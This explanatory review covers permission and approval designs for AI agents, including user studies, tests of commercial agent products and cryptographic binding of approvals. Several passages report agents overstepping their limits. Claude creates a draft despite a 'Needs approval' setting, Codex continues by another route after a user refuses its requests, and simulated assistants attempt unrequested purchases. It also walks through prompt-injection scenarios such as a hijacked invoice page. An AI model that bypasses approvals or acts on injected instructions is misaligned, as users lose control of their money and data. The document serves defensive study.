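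If a user writes "only pay suppliers I have paid before", a language model might turn this into a list of account numbers, and ordinary code might then check each payment against the list. A false account number from a compromised web page would not match. The protection could still fail if the model produced the wrong list, or if another model did the checking instead of code and the page misled it.

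Users write permissions in ordinary language in six of the 21 systems. Five offer a fixed menu of choices, such as "always", "once" or "never". One system, AC4A, offers both. Another five don't ask for permissions and instead predict them from the user's request or the context. The rest use structured rules, code that the user writes, or labels that separate private from public data.

Twelve systems enforce their rules with deterministic checks, and three of these also ask the user during the task. Others have a language model either judge each action or write the code that checks it. Michael and Roesner don't count model-written code as deterministic, because an injected instruction might reach the model that writes the code.

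They looked for systems that demand little of the user, state rules in a formally grounded way and enforce them deterministically, and concluded that none of the 21 does all three. However, they list one system, FORGE, under all three criteria without explaining why it falls short, so the safer conclusion is that such systems are rare.

Only six systems clearly let users change or withdraw a permission later, and two of those allow it only between sessions. Two other systems update their rules based on the user's answers, but the user cannot prevent or reverse these updates. If a user of one of these two systems mistakenly approved an attacker's request once, the attacker could benefit from it repeatedly.

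The systems also differ in what they assume can be trusted. Six don't specify an attacker, and most of the others are designed for a non-malicious agent that makes mistakes or follows injected text. Only six treat outside tools as possible attackers, although a compromised site may supply such tools.

*AC4A* (Sharma and Grossman, 2026) lets a user type a request for access to July's calendar, and a language model then drafts a formal permission for the user to review. But each application supplies the function that decides whether a request falls within a permission. Michael and Roesner note that the design depends on these suppliers being trustworthy. An attacker who took over the calendar application could presumably replace its function with one that allows every request.

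Revoking a permission in AC4A can also remove less access than the user expects. If two permissions overlap, revoking one leaves whatever access the other covers, and the user has to keep track of these overlaps.

### Five products in mid-2026

Michael and Roesner also tested five commercial products in late May and early June 2026: the Claude and ChatGPT chatbots, ChatGPT's agent mode, and two desktop agents, Anthropic's Claude Cowork and OpenAI's Codex. Using new accounts, they connected the chatbots to a test Gmail account and gave the desktop agents access to a folder. They assigned tasks that needed this access, such as drafting and sending an email, and repeated them under each available setting. Then they withdrew the access and tried the tasks again.

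Four of the products frequently asked the user to decide. The ChatGPT chatbot required approval for every action that a permission covered, and the researchers found no way to turn off these prompts or approve actions in advance. They warn that so many prompts may lead people to ignore warnings or grant too much permission.

ChatGPT's agent mode, which controls a browser on a remote computer, was the exception. Michael and Roesner found no permission settings for this browser, and the agent opened Gmail without asking for permission, which ChatGPT required outside agent mode. They conclude that users had no opportunity to approve or deny the agent's actions. This conclusion may be too strong, because they don't describe asking the agent to buy anything, and an agent could ask users to confirm purchases without offering a setting for them.

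The Claude chatbot had three settings for each permission: "Always allow", "Needs approval" and "Blocked". Claude created an email draft without asking, even though "Needs approval" was selected. The browser's log listed the request as needing no approval, and when the researchers asked why, Claude replied that it had inferred permission from their prompt. They reproduced this at least three times in June and July and reported it to Anthropic on 2 July.

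Michael and Roesner attribute the skipped approval to an undisclosed automated reviewer, a model that approves or rejects the agent's action in place of the user. Their evidence is indirect, because the log records that the program skipped the approval but not why, and a model's account of its own behaviour is unreliable. A fixed rule that treats drafts as harmless could have had the same effect.

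The setting's name was misleading. A user who wanted to approve every draft had no option except to block the tool. The draft did little harm, because the researchers had requested it and nobody had sent it. But a program that inferred permission for payments in the same way would approve the false invoice, because the user did ask the agent to pay.

The researchers found no way within Claude Cowork to withdraw access once a user had let it read or delete files in a folder. New sessions started without that access, but earlier sessions still had it when the user reopened them from the history. A warning in the program had suggested that starting a new task would end the permission. As far as the researchers could tell, to end it the user had to block access through the operating system, where possible, or uninstall Cowork.

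Automated review was more transparent in Codex, where a visible setting controlled it. The setting was off by default, and users who turned it on could turn it off again at any time. It covered every tool in a session, so a user could not let a model review file edits while personally approving emails.

*Towards Human-Centered Agent Authorization* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) surveyed 18 web agents and found similar problems across more products. According to Michael and Roesner's summary, the survey found overly broad permissions and missing or deceptive options for withdrawing them. It also found a gap between the authorisations users choose on screen and those that take effect in the underlying system. For example, a user might tell an agent to ask before sending mail, while the agent's access token lets it send mail without asking. The agent's program might honour the user's choice, but the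 mail service would not enforce it.

### What the products asked by late 2026

Anthropic has since changed how Claude asks for permission in Chrome. In March 2026, the "Ask before acting" mode was a form of plan approval. According to Anthropic's help page, Claude drew up a plan and, once the user approved it, worked independently within its limits. It asked again only for certain high-risk actions or if it encountered something outside the plan.

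In a later guide, Anthropic calls this mode "Manually approve" and says that Claude asks before each action. The user can therefore see each step, including the transfer in the invoice example, but has many more prompts to answer.

The new side panel defaults to "Automatically approve" rather than manual approval. In this mode, according to Anthropic, Claude reviews its own actions for safety and pauses when something needs approval. If the user switches to another mode, the panel keeps that choice for later sessions.

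In the default mode, Claude might still ask before paying the invoice. According to Anthropic's Chrome Web Store listing, Claude asks before some irreversible or potentially harmful actions, such as purchases. The listing doesn't mention bank transfers, though it would be odd to treat them as less serious than purchases.

In its safety advice, Anthropic tells users to choose manual approval if they want to review every action, and to always confirm sensitive tasks. It also recommends starting with trusted websites and avoiding sites that are unfamiliar or have content from unknown users. This would reduce the risk from instructions planted in a comment, but it doesn't help when an attacker has taken over a site the user already trusts.

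Anthropic says the side panel now runs as a Cowork session on some subscription plans, so the way Cowork treats old permissions may matter for browsing too. Michael and Roesner tested this only with files on the user's computer, so their finding may not apply to website permissions.

Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, offers most of the designs in one program. Documentation from Anthropic describes six modes:

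- Manual mode asks before most actions that edit files, run commands or use the network.
- "Accept edits" allows file changes in the working folder without asking.
- Plan mode normally holds back edits until the user approves a plan.
- Auto mode has a second model review actions.
- "Don't ask" refuses anything that would otherwise need a prompt, so the agent can do only what the rules already allow.
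- "Bypass permissions" removes nearly all prompts and checks.

Auto mode is now the default for interactive sessions in a terminal or the VS Code editor. It blocks some actions that resemble attacks described earlier, including browser actions that could send page content to another origin. It also blocks pointing a webhook at an outside host that doesn't fit the task, similar to the false address in Hossen's experiment. But a model judges whether the address fits, and an attacker's page may present the address as part of the setup.

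A user can also lift some blocks by giving approval in the conversation. The user must name the action and the detail that makes it dangerous, and the approval normally covers one action. A model still has to interpret what the user wrote.

Claude's auto mode respects a restriction that the user states in the conversation, but the program doesn't store it as a rule. If the program later shortens the conversation to save space, it may lose the message that contained the restriction. Anthropic recommends a deny rule for a firm guarantee.

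Some of Claude Code's prompts let the user approve much more than the action in question. A prompt about one command can include the option "Yes, and switch to auto mode", which also removes most later prompts. When a plan is ready, the first option is normally to approve it and continue in auto mode. If the user chooses this, the reviewing model checks most actions that go beyond the plan, instead of the user.

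Auto mode pauses after three blocked actions in a row, or 20 in total, and the program starts asking the user for permission again. This helps when the reviewer wrongly blocks a legitimate action. But an agent that keeps retrying an attacker's request, as some of Hossen's agents did, could eventually bring that request to the user for approval.

Tools can also require a prompt. If an MCP tool is marked as needing user interaction, Claude Code asks the user even when an existing rule allows the tool. In "Don't ask" mode, it refuses the call instead. The marker can only add a confirmation, but a hijacked tool could omit the marker.

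Google and OpenAI have also used modes, such as Auto Browse in Chrome and Agent Mode in ChatGPT Atlas, to control when an agent may act. Turning on such a mode allows the agent to act, but doesn't by itself specify an amount, a recipient or a destination for the user's data.

### Predicting the user's answer

Researchers have also tried to reduce the number of prompts by having a program learn what the user would decide. In *Janus*, Brigham, Bagdasarian and colleagues (2026) built a system for comparing different levels of user involvement. In their example, an agent receives an email asking it to forward details of a family reunion, and perhaps only the user can tell whether the sender is a relative.

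The researchers tested six permission assistants in three scenarios, with three simulated users answering the prompts. User input significantly strengthened privacy and security, and help from a model could reduce the mental effort of deciding. No design did best in every situation. Simulated users can show how a design handles a given pattern of answers, including careless ones, but not how often real people would answer that way.

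One of the assistants turns a single decision into a broader rule. According to *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), the Janus tests showed that a rule suited to one case may not fit a later one. For example, a user who approves a genuine invoice might end up with a rule that allows payment of every invoice from that supplier, including an altered one.

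In *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) tried to predict individual decisions about sharing personal data. They asked 205 people to train an imaginary assistant, using a website that presented situations involving health, finance, entertainment and other subjects. Participants' choices varied with the situation, the type of data and their concern for privacy, but each person chose fairly consistently in similar situations.

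The prediction system combines a language model, which is given examples of the user's earlier decisions, with another method that uses the choices of people with similar preferences. Together they predicted 85.1% of decisions correctly. Accuracy was 66.9% with no history from the user, and adding decisions from only one to four earlier requests improved it by 10.8%. Accuracy rose to 94.4% when the system predicted only the decisions for which it had high confidence.

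An overall accuracy of 85.1% means about 15 wrong decisions in every 100. A wrong refusal interrupts the task, while a wrong approval may disclose data that the user can't get back. Wu and colleagues report a precision of 92.8%. If they count "allow" as the positive answer, the participant would have refused about 7 in every 100 predicted approvals. An agent that needs several pieces of data for each task could quickly reach 100 approvals.

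Wu and colleagues found that participants often allowed too much or too little, so a system that predicts their choices accurately may repeat their mistakes. The choices were about sharing data in imaginary situations, so the results don't show how well the system would predict whether someone would approve a payment.

Past decisions are especially misleading when an attacker takes over a familiar site. If the user has always let the agent share a billing address with a supplier, a system that predicts the user's choices from that history will probably allow it again. The supplier's name, the type of data and the apparent purpose are the same, and the user's history doesn't show that someone else now controls the page.

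## Do people notice harmful requests?

Any design that leaves decisions to a person protects the user only if that person refuses harmful requests and still accepts useful ones. To measure this, researchers need a mix of requests that they already know to be harmful or harmless. The harmless ones are necessary because a person who refused everything would catch every attack but get nothing done. Browser makers mostly have counts of how often people press "Allow", which are weaker evidence.

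### From app lists to browser prompts

Felt and colleagues studied Android permissions in 2012, when apps still listed them at installation. They found that users paid limited attention to the permissions and had a limited understanding of them, according to a summary in *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026). The next year, Akhawe and Felt found in a large field study that people respond differently to browser security warnings depending on how the browser presents them, so inattention depends partly on design.

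Better design may help less when a trusted site asks for a permission. A browser shows a security warning because it detects a possible danger, and it can tell the user so. When a hijacked video-call site asks for the camera, the browser detects nothing unusual and shows its ordinary prompt.

The largest study of those ordinary prompts, Google's *Websites Need Your Permission Too* (Harbach, 2024), analysed 28 days of usage data from more than 100 million desktop installations of Chrome. Requests for notifications, location, microphone and camera made up 92% of all prompts. Users allowed 14.6% of these requests, denied 8.8%, closed 33.9% without answering and ignored 42.7%.

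Users allowed more than 60% of camera and microphone prompts, but only about 10% of notification and location prompts that appeared without a recent click or keypress. An intruder in the video-call page would therefore ask for one of the features that people allow most often.

Ignoring a browser prompt does no harm, because the feature stays off. It is also easy in desktop Chrome, which places the prompt beside the address bar, where it doesn't block the page. But an agent's approval prompt usually holds up the task until the user answers, which gives the user a reason to click a button.

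Allow rates also depend on the form of the prompt. Earlier Android studies found that people granted 86% of location requests. In desktop Chrome, people granted 27.4% after a recent click or keypress and 9.0% without one. Android's prompt covers the app and has no visible close button, and people often use phones and desktop computers for different purposes. The difference in rates doesn't show which group made better decisions.

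A recent click does not show that the user understands the request. Users granted location access three times as often after a click, but those who had just clicked were hardly more certain why the site requested it.

### The reasons people give

Harbach also collected 25,706 survey responses from people who had just seen a prompt. Respondents could choose several reasons. Of those who allowed access, 73.1% gave at least one reason that Harbach classified as rational, such as wanting a feature that needed the permission (46.5%) or trusting the site's developer (38.7%). Fewer thought the site would not work otherwise (9.1%) or wanted the prompt to go away (6.2%).

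These answers suggest that many people think about prompts, but they don't show that people can detect an attack. Someone on a hijacked video-call site may allow camera access because they want to make a call and trust the company that runs the site. Both reasons would count as rational, but the attacker would still gain access to the camera.

Among people who had ignored a prompt, 30.4% said they had not noticed it. The true figure could be higher or lower, because fewer than 2% of the people invited started the survey. Harbach warns that people who already found prompts annoying may have been less likely to answer.

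### When Chrome makes a prompt quieter

Chrome tries to reduce interruptions by showing some permission requests less prominently. In *Don't Interrupt Me*, Harbach, Bilogrevic and colleagues describe a model that predicts whether a user will grant a notification or location request. If the user seems very unlikely to grant it, Chrome shows a small label in the address bar instead of a full prompt. The request stays blocked unless the user clicks the label and allows it.

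The model uses the type of permission, the user's recent answers, whether the user has just clicked or typed, and the type of device. It does not use which site made the request. A separate list covers sites whose requests people rarely grant or whose notifications are disruptive, but a respected site that an attacker has just taken over would probably not be on it.

The researchers tested the system on more than 20 million requests and report a precision of 99%, meaning that users did not grant 99% of the requests that Chrome had made quieter. This figure does not measure how often refusing was the right choice.

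In the accompanying survey of about 13,100 people, 51% had not noticed the quieter prompt, and 25% of those asked said they were very or extremely likely to allow the request. Harbach and colleagues suggest that people's stated intentions may differ from their behaviour. But a prediction also counts as correct when someone would have granted the request and never saw the label. When asked what they would try first to allow a blocked request, 32% didn't know.

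Quieting still has a security benefit, because people can't grant a permission through a prompt they don't notice. Most respondents (84%) called it at least moderately helpful. The researchers expect fewer prompts to reduce accidental grants, but they did not test whether people examined the remaining prompts more carefully.

### When the page argues for a yes

Sites often explain a permission request in the page, before or beside the browser's prompt. Elbitar, Khodayari and colleagues (2025) studied these explanations in *Permission Rationales in the Web Ecosystem*, starting with 770,000 pages where Chrome users had seen permission prompts. They found explanations on about 85,000 pages and compared a sample of them with Chrome's data on users' answers.

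Allow rates were generally higher with explanations, by about 8 percentage points for neutral wording, 18 for positive wording, and 41 for overlays, which cover or darken the page and often point an arrow at the browser's prompt. With warnings about the consequences of refusing, the rate was 20 points lower.

These figures don't establish that the explanations changed people's minds. A site that covers the whole page with a message may need the permission more than other sites. Users who left when they saw the explanation never reached the browser's prompt, so they don't appear in the results. The researchers also collected the data on users' answers almost a year and a half after the pages, and some pages may have changed in between. They call for a controlled experiment.

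Elbitar and colleagues call explanations "effective" when they are associated with users granting permission more often. That may be fair on an honest site where the user needs the feature, but on a hijacked site, an explanation that gets more users to grant permission helps the attacker. The study found no sign that the wording made decisions easier. People who saw a site's own dialog before the browser's prompt were less likely to call the decision easy.

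If part of the 41-point difference is a real effect, attackers keep much of their influence despite Chromium's rule against site-written text inside prompts.

### One dangerous command

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a more direct test of whether people notice danger. The company hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study, in which they answered permission prompts while working in a test environment. Partway through each session, one prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only the displayed text changed, so approving it could do no damage. The testers knew they were in an evaluation, but not what it measured.

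The testers refused the dangerous command in 143 of 1,053 cases (13.6%). Auto mode's automated reviewer blocked 937 of the same commands (89.0%). It blocked 800 that the testers had approved and allowed only 6 that they had refused.

| | Reviewer blocked | Reviewer allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Person approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

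If either the person or the reviewer could stop a command, together they would have stopped 943 of the 1,053 (89.6%), compared with 89.0% for the reviewer alone.

The gain is small partly because people tended to catch the same commands as the reviewer. They refused 14.6% of the commands the reviewer blocked, but only 5.2% of those it missed. The second figure is imprecise because it comes from just six refusals, but it doesn't suggest that people are especially good at catching what a model misses.

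The calculation also assumes that people would behave the same way with a reviewer present. They might pay even less attention if they knew a model had already checked the command, or they might examine the remaining prompts more carefully if the reviewer removed most of the harmless ones. Anthropic's experiment did not test either possibility.

People refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The reviewer's rate stayed the same. This is the clearest evidence of approval fatigue in an agent product, though Anthropic doesn't say whether it randomized when the dangerous command appeared. If it did not, the people who reached 50 prompts may have differed from the others, for instance by clicking through prompts faster from the start.

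Fatigue explains only part of the poor result, because people approved about five in six dangerous commands even early in a session. Shorter sessions might have helped, but people would still have approved most of these commands.

The testers also had little reason to worry, because the environment existed only for the study and contained none of their own work. Someone might approve a destructive command there but refuse it on their own computer. Anthropic had a stake in the result, which it published to explain why it was making auto mode the default.

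The post doesn't report how often the reviewer blocked harmless commands. A reviewer that blocked everything would have scored 100% on the planted commands, so a score of 89% alone doesn't show good judgement. Gusto, a company that uses auto mode, reports that about 10% of its sessions included a block, but the post doesn't report how many of those blocks were mistakes.

### How Claude Code's users answer

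In ordinary use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts. Anthropic suggests that many users are clicking by reflex, but the figure has the same weakness as Chrome's allow rates, because a perfectly attentive user would also approve 97% of requests if 97% were harmless.

The experiment makes Anthropic's interpretation more plausible. The testers approved 86.4% of the dangerous commands, only about 10 percentage points below users' approval rate for all prompts. The two groups worked under different conditions, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that danger only modestly affected people's answers.

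Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents, which suggests that they give plans more thought than they give prompts about single commands. A plan describes the whole task and appears less often. However, users also reject plans because they want the work done differently, so the 39% does not measure how often they notice danger.

Many users also reduce the number of prompts themselves. In June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that allowed some shell commands without a prompt. Many of these rules covered a whole programming language, which in practice can allow almost any command. About 62% of users had bypassed permission checks or chosen "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with the checks bypassed.

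These choices grant standing permission. If a web page later redirects the agent to an already permitted command, the user may see no prompt. The 97% approval rate excludes these cases because it counts only the prompts that people receive.

Anthropic also compared manual approval with auto mode in real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. It used a model to judge how serious each harm was and whether the user had asked for it. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose their own modes, perhaps for different kinds of task, so the mode may not explain the difference. The percentages apply only to flagged sessions, so they don't show how often either mode leads to harm overall.

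### Eighteen requests in a simulated day

The refusal rate was much higher in a second experiment. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Ting Yan asked 113 people who did not work in software to supervise an assistant through a simulated day of emails and travel. The assistant attempted 18 actions, of which 11 were necessary for the tasks and seven went beyond what the user had requested. Yan calls these seven overreach, and they included trying to buy a $25 airport lounge pass and to read the user's private messages.

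Yan compared three designs. One group had to approve or refuse each action. A second group decided only on the ten actions that a model referred to them, which included all seven cases of overreach. A third group set rules before the day began, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things, and reading private information.

| Design | Participants | Average prompts per person | Overreach approved when prompted | All overreach blocked |
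|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approve every action | 34 | 18.0 | 40.3% | 60% |
| Model refers some actions | 44 | 10.0 | 46.1% | 54% |
| User writes rules | 35 | 10.9 | 66.8% | 40% |

People who answered every prompt approved 94.1% of the necessary actions and 40.3% of the overreaching ones, so they could often tell the two apart. In Qin and Duan's wallet study, however, people agreed to sign a phishing request nearly as often as a normal login.

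The 40.3% is an approval rate, not a rate of successful attacks, and some of the approvals may not have been mistakes. In the group that answered every prompt, 30 of 34 people let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight. The user hadn't asked for the call, but many people might welcome it. Without that action, the approval rate falls to 32%. Only 7 of 34 let the assistant announce publicly that they were travelling.

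### Rules that put off the decision

The group that wrote its own rules blocked the least overreach. After adjusting for the actions and their order, Yan estimates it blocked 20.1 percentage points less than the group that answered every prompt. It also blocked less than the group with the model, but that difference was no longer statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

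Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so they still had to make those decisions during the day. Of the 148 overreaching actions that went ahead in this group, participants approved 133, and the other 15 ran automatically under an "allow" rule.

None of the day's tasks required the assistant to read private information, so a "never" rule for that category could have protected participants without blocking any useful request. Only 10 of the 35 participants chose "never", while 23 chose "ask". "Ask" was an understandable choice because participants could not know that no useful request would come, but those who chose it approved most of the requests to read private information.

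Some people also approved actions they had earlier rejected. Before the simulated day, participants said how an assistant should handle similar situations. Participants in the rule-writing group later approved 24 of the 56 prompts involving overreach for which they had answered "never". They may have reconsidered when they saw the details, but an attacker could exploit this willingness to reconsider by supplying a convincing reason at that moment.

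The study can't show why people who wrote rules approved more. They saw prompts only for actions that their own rules had marked "ask", so their prompts were not fully comparable with the other groups'. Yan also added participants to this group after random assignment ended, though the original random sample gave a similar result.

Fewer prompts did not make people more careful in this study. The group with 18 prompts approved the smallest share of overreaching requests, and both groups with about 10 approved larger shares. Eighteen prompts may be too few to cause much fatigue. People who answered all 18 spent an average of about eight seconds on each.

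Participants reported feeling in control under all three designs, including the one that blocked the least. A company that chose a permission system based on user satisfaction could therefore pick the weakest one without noticing.

### Why the two experiments differ

Anthropic's testers refused 13.6% of dangerous commands, while Yan's participants refused about 60% of overreaching requests when they answered every prompt. Approval fatigue can't explain most of this gap, because Anthropic's testers refused only about 17% of dangerous commands even at the start of a session.

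The frequency of bad requests probably matters more. In Yan's simulation, more than a third of the actions were overreach, so participants soon had reason to expect more. Anthropic's testers saw one dangerous command in a whole session. After a long run of harmless requests, people may stop expecting harmful ones.

The participants also had different tasks. Yan told people to decide as though they were supervising a new assistant, so judging requests was their whole task. Anthropic's testers were working on code and had to stop to answer each prompt. Refusing a command might also have delayed their work, whereas Yan's participants lost nothing by refusing a lounge pass in a simulated day.

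The wording may have helped Yan's participants too. They read short, plain descriptions that included the amount, the recipient or the data involved, whereas Claude Code's users often have to judge a technical command. This difference in wording probably explains less of the gap than it might seem to, because Anthropic's testers were professionals and the planted commands were clearly dangerous.

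Neither experiment varied these conditions one at a time, so nobody can say how much each contributed. An attack through a compromised page would usually be more like Anthropic's experiment, because it would be rare and would arrive while the user was trying to do something else. The lower figure is therefore safer to plan for, even if people check more carefully when their own money is at stake.

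An attack could also be harder to spot than anything in either study. The planted commands were clearly dangerous, and Yan's descriptions of the actions were accurate. Neither study tested whether people notice a harmful request when one false detail from a hijacked page makes it look normal.

### What developers say they look for

Salerno and colleagues asked software practitioners how they decide. They interviewed 18 people who use AI agents and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions.

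Of those 107, 47.7% said they read permission requests carefully, 33.6% skim them, and 20.6% approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time, and the researchers think the true share is probably higher. One interviewee said, "There's no way that I can actually go through all the permission requests". Others said they approved requests without much thought when they had a deadline.

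The participants were volunteers describing their own habits, and they may read less carefully than they believe. In the survey, 73.0% said they fully understood what their agents were doing, but almost half the interviewees, who could explain themselves at length, said they understood only partly or not at all.

The survey is more useful for showing what makes people suspicious. Of the respondents, 76.6% look more closely at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges, and 63.6% do so when a request is unexpected. Two-thirds are less likely to approve a request that doesn't fit the task. But 98.1% are more willing to grant read-only access, and 57.0% are more willing to approve requests when they trust the tool or its vendor.

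These habits make sense when an agent makes an obvious mistake, but they work less well when an attacker has taken over something the user trusts. Comet's agent, for example, could leak the one-time password only after reading the user's mailbox, an action that seems harmless.

The altered invoice would raise hardly any of these suspicions. The user asked for the payment, expects the request, knows the supplier and recognises the amount. A payment is a serious action, so the user may well stop and read the prompt, but only the account number is wrong.

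Salerno and colleagues also warn against treating repeated approvals as a user's settled preference, since people may approve out of tiredness or haste. The warning applies to systems that predict a user's decisions from earlier ones, such as the one by Wu and colleagues.

When a user refuses a request, agents often look for another way to finish the task. One interviewee refused several requests from Codex while looking for a software fault. Codex eventually stopped asking and continued by another route, and the interviewee couldn't tell whether that route respected the earlier refusals. Finding another route is useful if the user objected only to one command, but if they objected to the whole idea, the agent may still carry it out. The researchers recommend that programs let people say whether they are refusing the command or the whole idea.

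## Can an approval be tied to the exact action?

A person who reads every prompt carefully can still approve the wrong thing. The prompt may misdescribe the action, for example if a button labelled "Save draft" sends a bank transfer. The action may also change after approval, as when a page swaps the payee's account between the user's click and the payment. Or each step may be acceptable on its own, but the steps together do something the user forbade. For example, a user might tell an agent to send an auditor only totals, then let it copy invoice data into a file, and later let it send that file to the auditor.

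Tying an approval to the exact action protects against misdescribed or altered actions, but not against harmful combinations of actions, because each step matches what the user approved.

### A record of the 240-euro payment

Suppose the supplier's real account number ends in 4410, and the altered invoice gives one ending in 7702. Before asking the user anything, trusted code outside the language model writes the proposed payment as a record:

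| Field | Value |
|---|---|
| Action | Bank transfer |
| From | The user's current account |
| To | The payee's full account number |
| Amount | 240.00 |
| Currency | EUR |
| Valid until | Ten minutes after the request |
| Approval number | A random number, valid once |

The record needs a standard form because programs can write the same payment in different ways. A program that compares text would treat "240" and "240.00" as different amounts. Ambiguity is more dangerous, because if a record could contain two amounts, the user might see one while the bank paid the other. *Approve What, Exactly?* (Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill, 2026) describes a design that allows one amount and one currency per request and refuses any field it does not recognise.

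Trusted code then shows these fields on a trusted display. The code takes them from the record, not from the agent's summary or a label on the page, because an attacker who controls the page can influence both.

Next, the code calculates a digest, a short value that changes if anyone alters even one digit of the record. When the user approves, their phone signs the digest with a private key that the agent cannot reach. The signature therefore covers every field, as with the signing devices and bank payment codes described earlier.

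Finally, the service that makes the payment checks the signature, compares the payment with the record and marks the approval as used. It refuses the payment if any field differs, the ten minutes have passed or someone has already used the approval. In Kodathala and colleagues' design, the service carries out the record it stored before the user approved, so the agent cannot supply new details.

Some approval records also need conditions. Course slides from UT Austin give the example of publishing a make-up quiz. The record lists the student, the opening and closing times and a digest of the questions, and requires that nobody has attempted the quiz yet. A useful condition for the invoice would be that the user has not already paid it. Without that condition, the agent could request a second approval for the same bill.

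### If the account number changes

Like the bank payment codes, the record protects against changes made after the user approves, but not against those made before. If a hijacked script swaps the account after the user has approved a payment to account 4410, the service refuses the payment. If the invoice already shows the attacker's account, 7702, when the agent reads it, every check passes, and the signature proves that the user approved a payment to the attacker.

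*The Verifiable Action Card* (Irshad, Mughees and colleagues, 2026) tests misleading labels and late swaps in a working browser agent. Before the agent submits a form, the paper's program reads the destination, recipient and amount from the form itself and shows them in a part of the browser that the page cannot alter. It checks the recipient and amount again as the request leaves the browser.

Across five models, attacks succeeded in 78% of runs with no prompt, 72% with an ordinary prompt based on the button's label, and none with the card. Agents completed about as many legitimate tasks with the card (78%) as without any prompt (80%).

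The test used a program in place of human users. The program refused every action that the card marked as high risk, so it could not overlook a warning. The result shows that the card exposed these attacks, but not how often a person would respond to it.

The card marks a payment as high risk if the recipient or amount does not appear in the user's instruction. In the invoice case, the user never gave an account number, so the card would flag both 4410 and 7702. This problem did not arise in the legitimate test tasks because they either had no outside recipient or used details the user supplied. The researchers report that the card did not wrongly block any of them, but this is weak evidence about tasks where the agent has to look up the payee. Someone who pays many new suppliers would see the warning on every genuine invoice and might learn to ignore it.

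The card also has no currency field, so a payment changed from 240 euros to 240 pounds could pass the second check. The card covers only the agent's actions, so a hijacked script in the bank's page could still send its own payment. To stop that, the bank would have to require a signed record for every payment.

### Consent integrity

Weng (2026), in *What You Approve Is What Executes*, defines the property that an approval system should have, and calls it consent integrity. It has four conditions:

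- A trusted program describes the action by examining the action itself, not the agent's account of it.
- The description includes every fact that matters for security, such as where data will go or whether a command deletes something permanently, even if the command is disguised.
- The user reads the description and answers it through a channel that the agent cannot draw on or answer.
- The approval permits no other action.

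Weng concedes that no program can meet the second condition for every action. Compiled code, for instance, may reveal little about its behaviour until it runs. A more realistic system would report every danger it can establish and mark whatever it cannot classify as "uninspectable" or high risk. This would avoid what Weng calls a silent approval bypass, in which a dangerous action goes ahead without the user seeing either the danger or a warning that the system could not inspect the action.

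Weng built a prototype for coding agents that analyses commands, describes them and refuses any command that differs from the approved one. Its guarantee depends on two things that Weng assumes exist but the prototype does not provide: a mechanism that forces every action through this process, and a protected channel to the user. Without the first, an agent could run commands another way, without approval.

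In a test on 1,330 documented ways of abusing ordinary Unix programs, taken from a public catalogue, the prototype flagged 90.0%. It silently passed the other 10.0%, all of which used programs on its trust list of tools it may allow without a prompt.

Weng also ran the prototype on 28,798 normal commands. It raised a prompt for 95.9% of them and marked 87.0% as uninspectable, mostly because the tool was not on the trust list. Adding tools to the list would reduce the prompts but give an attacker more trusted tools to abuse.

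The 90.0% also overstates the prototype's usefulness. The prototype identified a specific danger in only 405 of the 1,330 abuses, or about 30%. It marked another 792, about 60%, as uninspectable. Normal commands received that label more often than abusive ones, so it would do very little to help a user spot abuse. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the prototype, because the normal commands came from 6,503 different tools. A developer who uses a few dozen tools could add them to the list and see far fewer warnings, though each would be another trusted tool.

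A bank transfer is easier to describe than a command. It has a few fields with fixed meanings, so trusted code can show all of them without working out what the transfer will do.

### What binding, display and a second device each add

Kodathala and colleagues set two conditions for an approval to protect the user. An attacker who controls the agent must be unable to produce the approval, and the approval must cover exactly the action the system carries out. They add that each approval should work only once, that trusted code should write what the user sees, and that an outsider should be able to verify the approval's signature. Standing grants should stay within the limits the user approved, and an agent should not be able to obtain approval by sending many requests.

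One study examined ten software packages that developers use to build agents. It could test whether an approval was tied to the exact action in eight approval mechanisms. Three prevented changes after approval, one did so only partly, and four let someone other than the user change what the agent would do. The study could test seven mechanisms for flooding, and none limited the number of approval requests in a run. These results apply to the packages' default mechanisms, and a careful developer can add protection.

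The researchers then built their own system, Agent Step-Up (ASU). It places a gateway, which is a separate computer, between the agent and the services the agent uses. The gateway shows each action on the user's phone and carries it out after the phone signs the approval. To find out what each protection contributes, the researchers compared ASU with versions that lacked one or more of them.

ASU reliably tied each approval to a particular action. When an approval covered a whole session instead, every attempt to swap the action, reuse the approval or extend a standing grant to a new recipient succeeded. None of these attempts succeeded against ASU. The researchers expected this because a service that compares the requested action with the approved record will refuse a different action.

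They also used Tamarin, a tool for checking security proofs, to show that binding holds under three assumptions:

- The user decides from the trusted fields and not from the agent's explanation.
- Only the phone's owner can register its first key.
- The page that requests the signature shows the record being signed.

The last assumption matters because the phone signs a digest without showing what the digest represents. Under ASU, the user therefore still has to trust a web page, but it is one served by the gateway instead of the pages the agent visits. The user also has to trust the gateway itself and the phone.

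The trusted display stopped far more attacks when the agent lied. In 609 pairs of user tasks and attacks from AgentDojo, a standard set of tests for agents, 54% of attacks succeeded when the approval request contained only the agent's description, compared with 3% with ASU's card. But the simulated user compared every field with the task, which the researchers say is better than any person would do. When the simulated user instead believed the agent's explanation, which also appears on the card, 54% of attacks succeeded even with the card. Removing the explanation cut this to 5%. Leaving it out therefore seems sensible, although some users may want to know why the agent is asking.

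The researchers also had 15 language models decide whether to approve requests. The models refused 30% of attacks when they saw only the agent's description and 98% when they saw the card. In one attack, the agent sent a report to the user's boss, as requested, but added a hidden recipient. All 15 models approved this request when they saw the agent's description and refused it when they saw the card, which listed both recipients.

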